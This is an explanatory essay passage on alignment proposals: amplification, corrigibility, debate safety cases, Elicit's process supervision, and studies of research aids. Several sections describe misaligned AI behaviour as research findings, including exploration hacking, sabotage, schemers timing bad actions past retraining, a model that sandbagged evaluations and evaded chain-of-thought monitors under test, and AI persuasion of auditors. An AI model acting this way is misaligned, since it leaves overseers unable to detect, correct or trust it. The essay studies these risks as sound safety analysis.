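2. When H is well-meaning and so are her assistants, the team they form is well-meaning too.
3. Distillation passes the team's intentions on to the next model.

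If all three hold, every later model is well-meaning, however capable it becomes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known criticism of this argument in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies.

The first model is weak and only copies simple answers, but Yudkowsky doubts that a weak model could copy a person faithfully enough. Imitating someone is often harder than outperforming them. For example, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He concludes that a machine able to copy people well may already be dangerous, before the scheme has made anything safe. Christiano replies that the copies can be poor. They would make many mistakes, but he hopes to design the scheme so that a less intelligent copy is less useful but no less well-meaning.

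Yudkowsky objects mainly to the claim about teams. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese, but the man can't use that understanding to order the food he likes. Similarly, if a team understands something that none of its members does, the members can't use that understanding to act on their good intentions.

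His example is a team whose members know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working at the end of that day. Their task is to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that takes real knowledge of calculus. He thinks they could do it only by running an algorithm that none of them understood, so none of them could tell whether it was serving a good purpose.

Christiano agrees that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful computation. But he argues that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best, so the task is to combine assistants in ways that add ability without adding that kind of search. He thinks the dispute is about whether thinking can be split into pieces that people understand, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. Ought's film-review experiment was much too small to do that.

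The claim about distillation would hold if the copy were exact. Yudkowsky explains why with the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also uses the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. Anyone can test that the program solves the puzzle, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would not add any behavior of its own, and Yudkowsky finds this the most exciting part of Christiano's idea.

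Whether an inexact copy of a person can be trusted depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but five IQ points duller. He would not trust a copy that people merely couldn't tell apart from Christiano, because it could differ from him in any way that people can't detect.

Christiano does not expect exact copies either. He relies on a smarter overseer that can inspect the model's reasoning and spot harmful side effects, and on methods for finding the rare situations in which the model would behave badly. He writes that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Both would also have to be efficient, because he thinks even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the scheme uncompetitive.

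A small weakness in any of these steps matters more because the loop repeats. If each round has a 99% chance of preserving the model's intentions, they have about a 74% chance of surviving 30 rounds. At 95% per round, that chance falls to about 21%.

### Corrigibility

In response to this compounding, Christiano argues that the loop only has to preserve corrigibility, a disposition to stay correctable, rather than a complete set of human values. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he describes a corrigible AI as one that helps people find and fix mistakes in how they built it, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control.

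An AI with slightly wrong values would normally build successors with the same wrong values. A corrigible AI that had slightly misunderstood its overseer would still know that she wants the misunderstanding fixed, so it would try to build successors that understand her better. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a stumble to either side leads back to the middle.

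Suppose every round adds one unit of drift, so that the total after 30 rounds is 30 units. If the system also removes a fifth of its existing drift each round, the total levels off at five. But if corrigibility breaks down at four units, the system passes that point in the eighth round, and nothing corrects the drift after that. So the argument works only if corrigibility can survive much more drift than each round adds, and nobody has measured either quantity.

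Christiano thinks corrigibility is fairly easy to learn. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of someone's values to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. A smarter AI should predict this better. As Christiano reports it, Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons rather than be a rule it reasons about. He concedes that an AI could learn corrigible reasoning and still fail in unfamiliar situations.

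*The limits of corrigibility* (2018) argues that, outside a few simple examples, a strongly corrigible AI still has to work out what people value, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and long-term. For example, to keep its overseer in control, an AI must avoid manipulating her. If it advises her for years, it will affect what she believes and wants, so it needs some idea of which influences she would accept.

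### Can an AI learn corrigibility safely?

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai raised a problem that comes from decomposition. A person who reads long, strange messages might come across one that manipulates her, so Christiano had proposed giving each copy of H only small, familiar questions. Wei Dai doubts that an H restricted in this way could still be corrigible.

He compares her to a translator, whose skill lies largely in reactions to whole sentences, which she can't put into words. If she sees only fragments, she can't use that skill. To help without taking over, an AI also needs a sense of who the user is and what the user probably meant. An AI assembled from small pieces would take requests too literally and not notice when they were ambiguous. It could try to learn the missing skills from other people, but it would face the same problem, because long exchanges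 might corrupt those people and short ones would leave out much of what they know.

A commenter thought that an H who gets plenty of information may be competent but open to manipulation, while an H who gets very little may be safe but not very useful. The commenter was unsure whether any amount in between would make H both safe and useful enough.

Wei Dai imagines a user who asks her AI to make some money. The AI secretly breaks into her bank because it doesn't realise she would object. Christiano replies that this would be a mistake, not a failure of corrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew she would correct it. He wants to reliably rule out only incorrigible behaviour, and expects a competent AI to avoid most simple mistakes.

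An innocent-looking question can also lead to incorrigible behaviour. An AI might ask what the user's values are, and then which behaviour is best according to those values. Its estimate of her values will be slightly wrong, and the best plan under that estimate may include stopping her from correcting it. Christiano would instead have the AI ask what it should do, given its best guess about her values, because a good answer to that question leaves room for checking with her. H would have to choose correctly between such questions throughout the tree.

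By the end of the exchange, Wei Dai had decided he had misunderstood the term, and he asked Christiano to complete the sentence "It actually means ___" so that he could correct his post. Christiano said he had no simple definition and called the objection reasonable but not decisive. The induction needs a definite property that each round can pass on to the next, and in 2018 nobody could say exactly what that property was.

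The problem was still open in 2026, when *Corrigibility Transformation* reported that earlier work had not specified any goal that was both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. The paper proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. That may help with a single AI agent, but Christiano's induction also requires corrigibility to survive when many copies work as a team.

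### A safety case for debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) sets out what developers would have to show about a system they had trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research.

One copy of the system answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing research that would take people a week or two. It sends out something like a scientific paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is sabotage, such as faked data in a safety study. Their argument depends on four claims.

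**Training has taught the system to play well.** Both debaters must be trained until neither could do much better with a different strategy. Developers can see when training stops producing gains, but the model might have stopped improving because it was holding back. Training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a debater could refute some kind of false claim but never raises the objection, training can't reinforce it, and those claims will keep winning.

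Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One of their ideas for detecting it is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If he starts to beat her much more often, she was probably not playing her best. The test could miss this if Bob was also holding back. They say nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap. They guess that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium, but they have no evidence for this.

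**Good play produces correct answers.** Developers can't check this directly on questions that are too hard for them. Buhl and colleagues instead compare the debate with an imaginary exhaustive version, in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. The real debate has to give nearly the same result, and obfuscated arguments could prevent that. A later proof shows that prover-estimator debate avoids this problem when arguments are stable, but Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that the arguments in AI research are stable.

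The exhaustive version also has to reach the truth, and it might not, because experienced researchers can't always defend their judgement step by step. A debater could use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who saw only one sub-claim would not notice. Random errors by judges should average out over training, but shared biases would not, such as the preference for long critiques shown by Kenton and colleagues' AI judge.

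The experiments by Elasky and colleagues are relevant to one small part of this claim. Where debate helped their judges, it mostly led them to accept fewer wrong solutions. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces the model's faulty reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

**The system stays honest in use.** A model may meet unfamiliar questions after training, or it may have behaved well only because it was in training. The developers therefore continue to subject every answer and action to debate and regularly retrain the model, so it faces the same incentives as before. Buhl and colleagues consider this part of the argument straightforward, as long as the developers can show that they retrain often enough.

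**The remaining errors must not be able to cause a disaster.** Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a skilled enemy had chosen it. The developers then have to show that sabotage takes more bad actions than the system can get away with. Suppose sabotage takes 30 bad actions, and the system performs 10,000 actions in a run. If one action in 1,000 is bad on average, at random, the chance of 30 or more bad actions is about one in four million. At three in 1,000, the chance is about 52%. The developers' case therefore needs a tight limit on the error rate, which nobody can yet supply.

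A scheming system would choose when to misbehave, so it could behave perfectly for weeks and then take 30 bad actions in a row. To prevent that, the developers would have to retrain it more often than every 30 actions, and the retraining would have to take effect immediately. Several runs might also coordinate, so the developers reset the datacentre each time.

The argument covers only low-stakes uses, in which a few bad actions can't do great harm, and it leaves out questions that involve value judgements. It would not cover a system that controlled a company's security, because retraining after a disaster would be too late. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend it, for example by running debates on possible actions before the system takes any, but they are far from confident that this will work.

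The copy that answers developers' questions needs a separate safety case, even though it is much like a reasoning aid. It could manipulate researchers, give them misleading advice, or weaken their judgement if they rely on it too much. Leaving the decision to humans removes the risk of sabotage inside the datacentre, but not these risks.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. The sketch is still useful because it shows which results are missing. Most experiments so far have studied judge accuracy, and improving it would support only part of the second claim.

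### Whether developers train this way

According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using iterated amplification, debate or any similar protocol in production. This is limited evidence, because companies don't publish everything about how they train their models.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It is more hopeful about debate than about training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and relying on it to generalise well, citing debate's theoretical properties. It describes testing on tasks where AI could surpass people as a crucial step that has yet to be done.

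Kenton and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, took a step in that direction in August 2026 with debate training on mathematics problems. They present it as an experiment, not as the way the company trains its products.

Iterated amplification seems further from use. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among the techniques that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Elasky and colleagues note that developers use AI judgements to train models on work that a program can't grade. But a model that rates an answer by itself has no opponent to point out what it missed.

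## How reasoning aids work and what they do for researchers

A reasoning aid has to present its work in a form users can check, and users have to check it. Elicit, Ought's research assistant, is a useful example because Ought designed it around steps that users can inspect. Other researchers have since measured how well some of those steps work.

### From a question to a table of papers

Ought describes a sensible procedure using the example of a researcher who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She decides which supplement she means and what benefit she hopes for, then searches for papers. For each paper, she asks whether it studied people like her, whether it was a randomised trial or a review of such trials, and whether it has serious flaws. She drops the papers that fail these checks and summarises the rest. If none are left, she broadens the question and searches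 again.

Elicit automates much of this. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, describe the version they tested in February and March 2025:

1. The user types a question, and Elicit picks the 500 papers that it ranks as most relevant from a database of over 126 million.
2. Elicit proposes criteria for keeping a paper, which the user can edit.
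3. It applies every criterion to every paper and puts the results in a spreadsheet, with a column for each criterion.
4. It gives each paper a score, in which the more important criteria count for more, and keeps the papers above a threshold.
5. It extracts data from those papers and drafts a review.

The user can overrule Elicit's decisions along the way.

A question about a single paper can be split further. In a public question-and-answer session in 2022, Ought showed how it might break down "Was this a double-blind study?", meaning a study in which neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment:

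- Did the study keep participants from knowing their treatment?
  - Did it use a placebo?
    - Where does the paper mention placebos?
      - Does a given passage say that this study used one?
  - Could people tell which group they had been put in?
- Did the study keep the researchers from knowing too?

At the lowest level, a model gets one paragraph and one simple question. It might return a confidence level and the phrases it relied on. This is the amplification step from Christiano's scheme, with AI models at the lower levels of the tree, but without the further training that would replace the tree with a single fast model.

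The user can catch some errors easily. If the model incorrectly identifies a placebo because the paragraph mentions one used in another study, she will see the mistake as soon as she reads the highlighted phrase. She is less likely to notice if the model missed the relevant paragraph, because nothing there is highlighted. Ought's human judges had the same trouble when a quotation was missing from an argument about a film.

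### Supervising the process

Ought describes Elicit as an example of process supervision, in which designers check or reward each step of the work. Under outcome supervision, they look only at the result.

Ought's example of outcome supervision is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One part of it predicts how the game will change after a move, but the training adjusted all the parts together to win more often, so no part has to represent anything a person would recognise. Ought contrasts this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers had no record of similar launches to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood each module and the plan for deploying them.

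One of Ought's two arguments for supervising the process is that many important questions have no outcomes to learn from in time. Nobody can train a system now on the effects a vaccine policy will have in thirty years. If developers rely on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations, and lag at forecasting, policy and alignment research.

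The other argument is about safety. A system trained on outcomes learns to get good evaluations, and tampering with the evaluation may be easier for a clever enough system than doing the work. Designers may avoid this problem if they instead build a system from parts whose roles they understand and train no part on the overall score. Ought calls this "safety by construction".

This second argument applies to a candidate safe AI as much as to a reasoning aid. When a forum reader asked whether Elicit was safe because it only gave advice, Ought replied that a very capable AI that gives advice is not much different from one that acts. Its case for alignment rested instead on giving small models narrow, well-defined tasks. A small model has less room to scheme unnoticed, and people can more easily give good feedback on a narrow task. The reader worried that the individual models might be misaligned,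 or that a well-made system of them might pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Ought did not claim to have ruled out either problem. It expected to need some end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system to improve its final results, but thought that using less of it would still help.

Process-based systems may not be able to compete with systems trained end to end. Ought concedes that designers can almost always improve a system on any single measure of performance by training all its parts together, after which the parts no longer make sense separately. End-to-end systems have already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. Ought suggested that an advanced process-based system might include a component that rejects any change that would blur another component's role. But a reader of Ought's essay asked why the people maintaining the system would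 install such a component when they were under strong pressure to get better results. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, since a company could train one general vision module and use it in many different robots. That would give companies a reason to keep systems modular, but people might not be able to understand the modules.

### When a model's written reasoning is a poor guide

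Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another AI can read each step of this text, called a chain of thought, so it seems to provide process supervision without extra work. But one model writes all of it, and it may leave out some of what led to the answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

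These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they concern what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and inferred that Astra might be able to evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, it concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

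Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of the network repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged OpenAI to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

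Elicit's design partly avoids this problem. A user who wants to know whether a study had a placebo can read the paragraph the model selected, regardless of how the model chose it. This protection weakens as each part of the system does more. If a single call to a powerful model reads 40 papers and decides which matter, the user can check that every citation supports its sentence, but she can't see why the model left out the other papers. Ought's argument depended on the parts being small, and a company that wants better answers has a reason to make them bigger.

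### How Ought came to build a product

Ought first asked whether people could judge an expert's work by splitting it into small pieces, which is the question that matters for a candidate safe AI. Christiano, who sat on its board and donated to it, hoped AI systems might one day replace the people in its experiments. He wanted the method to work well before AI became powerful enough to require it.

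In 2019 Christiano also gave a reason to support the work even if his alignment scheme failed. He said that work is much easier to delegate when the result can be judged quickly. For example, it is easier to get someone to run a conference that attendees rate highly than one that helps them work out how to get what they want. If Ought learned to delegate tasks whose results are hard to judge quickly, it would help AI to assist people with long-term problems, instead of mainly designing new technologies or manipulating people. He was more confident that this problem was real than that his understanding of alignment was correct.

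Ought said in 2022 that it had turned to building a product partly because it had struggled to choose tasks for its experiments. Its researchers could have tested decomposition, or splitting up reasoning, on essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether decomposition or the choice of task was to blame. Their findings also seemed unlikely to hold elsewhere. A product would give them real tasks and users who cared whether the reasoning was sound.

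One of Ought's co-founders described two connections between Elicit and alignment, replying to a forum reader who thought Elicit looked impressive but had little to do with alignment. First, Elicit tested whether AI built from understandable subtasks could keep up with AI built by end-to-end training, which Ought considered less safe for powerful systems. Second, it would make AI more useful for policy and other important research, giving people better advice as they dealt with more advanced AI. Ought's two criteria for success matched these connections, since Elicit was supposed to greatly increase good reasoning in the world and teach people something about safe designs for very capable AI.

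A product can succeed as a research tool but fail as a test of decomposition. Ought recognised that the most useful feature for customers might teach it nothing about alignment, and that the best fix for a poor answer might be a larger model. In that case, users would get better research, but decomposition would have lost to the larger model or never been tested. Having many satisfied users is therefore little evidence that decomposition is a safe way to build powerful AI. To show that it is, someone would have to compare decomposed and end-to-end systems on the same tasks and find that the decomposed ones were safer.

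The second connection depends on who uses the tool and for what. A reader asked Ought whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to make a large difference to capabilities research, it should be very useful for safety research too. It also said it planned to favour safety researchers, especially those working on conceptual questions, but was "not doing this very well today". The reply is incomplete, because a tool that helps everyone equally doesn't give safety research more time to catch up.

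Ought (2023) announced in September 2023 that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which became a separate public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume its work if Elicit made money.

Elicit has grown quickly. It had about 1,500 monthly users in 2021 and reported more than 200,000 at the time of the split, when it raised $9 million. In a later funding round, which valued it at $100 million, Elicit reported more than 400,000 and said it would expand beyond academic research to help organisations make decisions.

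In August 2026 Elicit launched a Research Agent, which gathers evidence from papers, patents, clinical trials, the web and a customer's own files. Users can follow its reasoning as it works and trace each claim to a source. On Elicit's own test of advice about drug development decisions, the agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The test scores the reasoning as well as the final answer, which fits Ought's original argument. Because Elicit built the test, the result is weak evidence that its agent is better.

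Elicit's announcement describes six customers who use the agent for work such as vaccine trials, market forecasts and patent applications. None of them works on AI safety, though the company still aims to increase good reasoning, and some of its users may well be safety researchers. Ought's 2022 plan included helping researchers answer questions such as what assumptions lie behind an experimental result. The laboratory in the earlier example needs this kind of help, but six examples from business and medicine don't show whether Elicit can provide it for alignment.

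### Microscopes and guardian angels

Elicit helps people learn from papers, while microscope AI would help them learn from an AI model by looking inside it. Hubinger includes it among his proposals for safe advanced AI and credits the idea to Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work. Developers would train a model to predict a dataset, then use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned. The model would never act, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions.

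Suppose a laboratory trained a model to predict, from records of past training runs, which AI systems would later misbehave. With microscope AI, researchers would examine how the model makes its predictions, rather than just use it to make a prediction about their new method. They might find that the predictions depend heavily on a feature of the training data that they had never thought important, and they could then test that feature in their own experiment.

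Because people study the model rather than act on its outputs, rewarding exactly the right thing in training matters less than it would for a candidate safe AI. Inner alignment still matters, because a model with goals of its own might influence what people find when they look inside it. Developers would have to check that it was only predicting and not planning. The design also can't replace AI systems that write software or run factories, so it wouldn't stop companies from building them.

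The main difficulty is that the tools would have to extract knowledge people don't already have, and it is harder to understand a new idea inside a network than to recognise a familiar one. Ought saw interpretability as complementary to its own approach, because when a system does more of its work in understandable steps, people need to find out less by looking inside its models.

Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched several aids that work with the user's own thinking. Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* describes five, of which three bear directly on judgement:

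- A "deep briefing" tool would summarise the main considerations in a decision, as a well-informed expert assistant might, and let the user expand any part.
- "Reflection scaffolding" would act like a patient coach. It would ask probing questions, notice what the user's wording or tone of voice suggests is important to her, and push back when that would help.
- A "guardian angel" would warn people when they were about to do something that they could seriously regret.

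The other two are personal courses of study and systems that recommend content people will be glad to have seen. All five are sketches meant to encourage others to build something, so there are no results to report. Forethought expects such tools to lead to fewer obvious errors and more decisions that people still approve of later.

A briefing on the laboratory's training method could be tested much like the aids in the sandwiching experiments. A "guardian angel" coach is harder to test. If it warns a researcher not to release a model and she listens, nobody finds out whether she would have regretted the release. The coach would also need to know a lot about her to be useful, which would make it better able to manipulate her.

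### What literature tools find and miss

Lau and Golder compared Elicit with four published reviews of medical and public-health research. They entered each review's question, adjusted the criteria to match, and counted how many of the relevant studies Elicit kept. The totals in the table include studies that Elicit found but the original reviewers had missed.

| Review topic | Relevant studies Elicit kept | Not among its first 500 | Found but rejected | Kept by Elicit, missed by reviewers |
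|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 16 of 58 | 31 | 11 | 2 |
| Physical activity | 13 of 51 | 27 | 11 | 1 |
| Fertility treatment | 36 of 52 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 16 of 45 | 21 | 8 | 4 |

On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies, while the original searches found 94.5%. But about 42% of the papers Elicit kept belonged in the review, compared with under 8% of the records that the original reviewers had to screen. That is good enough for someone who wants a few good papers quickly, but not for someone who has to be sure she hasn't missed a dangerous side effect.

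The pattern of Elicit's errors bears on Ought's argument about inspectable steps. Across the four reviews, Elicit missed 125 studies. It rejected 34 of them during screening, where the spreadsheet shows how each paper did on each criterion. One of the 34 met all the criteria but scored 4.8, and the threshold required a score above 4.8. A careful user could spot and reverse a mistake like that, and could also spot the nine papers on physical activity that Elicit kept although they were published before the cut-off date.

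The other 91 never appeared among the first 500 papers, so the user had nothing to inspect. At least 76 were in the database that Elicit searches, which means the ranking caused most of these failures. Lau and Golder describe this step as less transparent and harder to reproduce than a traditional search, so nearly three-quarters of the misses happened at the step that users could check least. The lesson for builders is that users can check a process only as well as they can check its least inspectable step. This still applies, although Elicit has changed a good deal since the test and may now do better.

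Elicit does better when people give it the papers and ask it to extract facts. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, it answered three questions about each of 30 papers and found all the relevant information in 80 of the 90 attempts. It made no mistakes about study design and only two small omissions about who took part. It did worst on the third question, which was specific to each review, and found everything for only 22 of the 30 papers.

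Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared Elicit's extractions with a human reviewer's. Elicit gave more information in 29.3% of cases and equivalent information in 20.7%. In the remaining half, its answer matched only partly or differed. They advise having a person check the results. In *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, one of three reviewers checked everything that Elicit extracted.

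Such checking reduces the time an aid saves. Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* cites time savings of up to 80% on systematic reviews, as reported by researchers who use the tool. The studies of accuracy did not measure whether reviewers finished sooner or reached better conclusions.

### Whether people work faster, and how anyone would know

Software development has better evidence on speed, and writing code is a large part of AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced programmers brought real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Many earlier studies had found that AI helped, but they often used artificial tasks.

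In the trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards they estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. If experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up their own work, researchers' reports that an aid improves their judgement deserve even more caution, because bad judgement is harder to notice than slow work.

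METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals run from a clear reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

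The study ran into trouble because people who expected the most from AI no longer wanted to risk working without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

For example, suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI cuts the first to 2 hours and makes no difference to the second. If she submits only the second, the trial finds no effect, although AI would reduce her total work from 40 hours to 22. Other problems also affected the results. Developers who used several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and some developers produced work of different quality with and without AI.

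By mid-2026, estimates for people who build AI were much higher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's overall output under every model he considered (Kwa, 2026). He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

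In a simple model where research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output if code quality and everything else stay the same. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by only 59%. Even a true doubling would mostly show that researchers can build and run experiments faster, not that they draw better conclusions from them.

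Studies that measure the quality of people's work with AI are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that human-AI combinations scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical combination would beat only about 41% of the attempts by the better one. The combinations did relatively well on creating content but relatively badly on decision-making tasks, which is discouraging for anyone building a decision aid.

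In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updated the review with newer studies and put the disadvantage at 0.35 standard deviations. The disadvantage has persisted, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the update doesn't show that combinations have become worse. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers with minimal human involvement. The update is itself an ambitious use of AI as a research aid, and it should be checked in the same way as Elicit's extractions.

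Comparing a person who uses an AI aid with the better of the person alone and the AI alone is too strict a test for some aids. A researcher trying to find out whether an AI is trustworthy can't hand the decision to that AI, however well it scores on other questions.

### Over-reliance and persuasion

An aid can harm judgement without giving a false answer. Someone who already believes that a training method is safe can use the aid to collect papers that agree with her. Ought distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from people who seek it out. To help the first group, Elicit showed possible critiques next to a paper when it could find them, and did not rank papers higher for having many citations. Ought expected to be able to do less about the second group, though better tools might make their misleading arguments easier to expose.

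Reliance can also grow until users no longer want to check anything by hand. One developer in METR's second trial completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. That may be reasonable in programming, where a program either works or doesn't. But in safety research, a person who can no longer assess a method without the aid cannot independently tell when the aid has misled her.

Persuasion is a more direct threat, because AI models have become very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for assigned positions on British policy in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a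 neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. AI also influenced what people did. In another experiment, it raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

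This is awkward for anyone who builds a reasoning aid, since such an aid is mostly meant to supply a lot of relevant information quickly. The restriction that removed the AI's advantage would also make Elicit nearly useless.

The experiment measured changes of opinion on policy, and some of the people who changed their minds may have had good reasons, so it doesn't show that AI makes people's beliefs less accurate. The participants also weren't alignment researchers. The AI's advantage over human persuaders fell only from 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue to 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

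Builders can test for this before they give an aid to safety researchers. They could choose questions with known answers, plant a convincing error in some of the aid's analyses, and ask users for a verdict before and after they see the analysis. If users move towards the aid's conclusion about as often when it is wrong as when it is right, the aid is persuading them without helping them to judge, even if they report that it was very useful.

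## When the aid does the alignment research itself

A research aid can gradually take over alignment research. It might start by finding papers and criticising drafts, then run experiments, and eventually choose what to study and decide what the results mean. At that point it is doing the research itself. Researchers who can no longer check its conclusions have to trust it, much as they would have to trust a candidate safe AI.

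### Where people stop being able to check

The laboratory with the new training method could use an aid for any of these tasks:

| What the aid does | What the researcher can check | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finds papers | Whether each paper supports the claim | Papers the aid left out |
| Criticises drafts | Whether each objection is sound | Flaws the aid didn't mention |
| Runs experiments | The code, the data and a repeat run | Poor choices buried in a mass of detail |
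| Chooses what to study | Whether the project looks sensible | Better projects the aid never proposed |
| Decides what the results mean for safety | Whether the argument is convincing | Whether the conclusion is true |

When the aid finds papers or criticises a draft, the researcher still makes the argument herself. She can look for omissions by running another search or asking a colleague to read the draft.

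Experiments are harder to check, although other people can repeat them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour in a model involves many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. An AI agent can also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In their example, the agent saves a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model taking the test can tell that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human work might not think to check the file name. The researcher can repeat a sample of the experiments and choose the measures herself, but if the aid runs thousands of experiments, she will see only a small part of them.

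Human checking fails when the aid chooses the research and decides what it implies about a new model. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body that reads the results of a grant but did none of the work. People in that position have no safe way to test a verdict that the model is harmless.

A simple calculation shows how far wrong such a verdict can be. Suppose the laboratory initially gives a new model a 50% chance of scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The aid runs ten studies. A safe model would pass all ten, and a scheming model would have a one in three chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a model that passes them all has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of being a schemer.

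Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 11, and ten more studies with the same assumption would not reduce that chance. Each study might be sound if its assumption is granted, so the researcher could check all ten and still accept a badly mistaken overall estimate.

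The aid therefore has to be trustworthy once people accept its interpretation of the evidence, even if a person still signs the release.

### The case for automating the research

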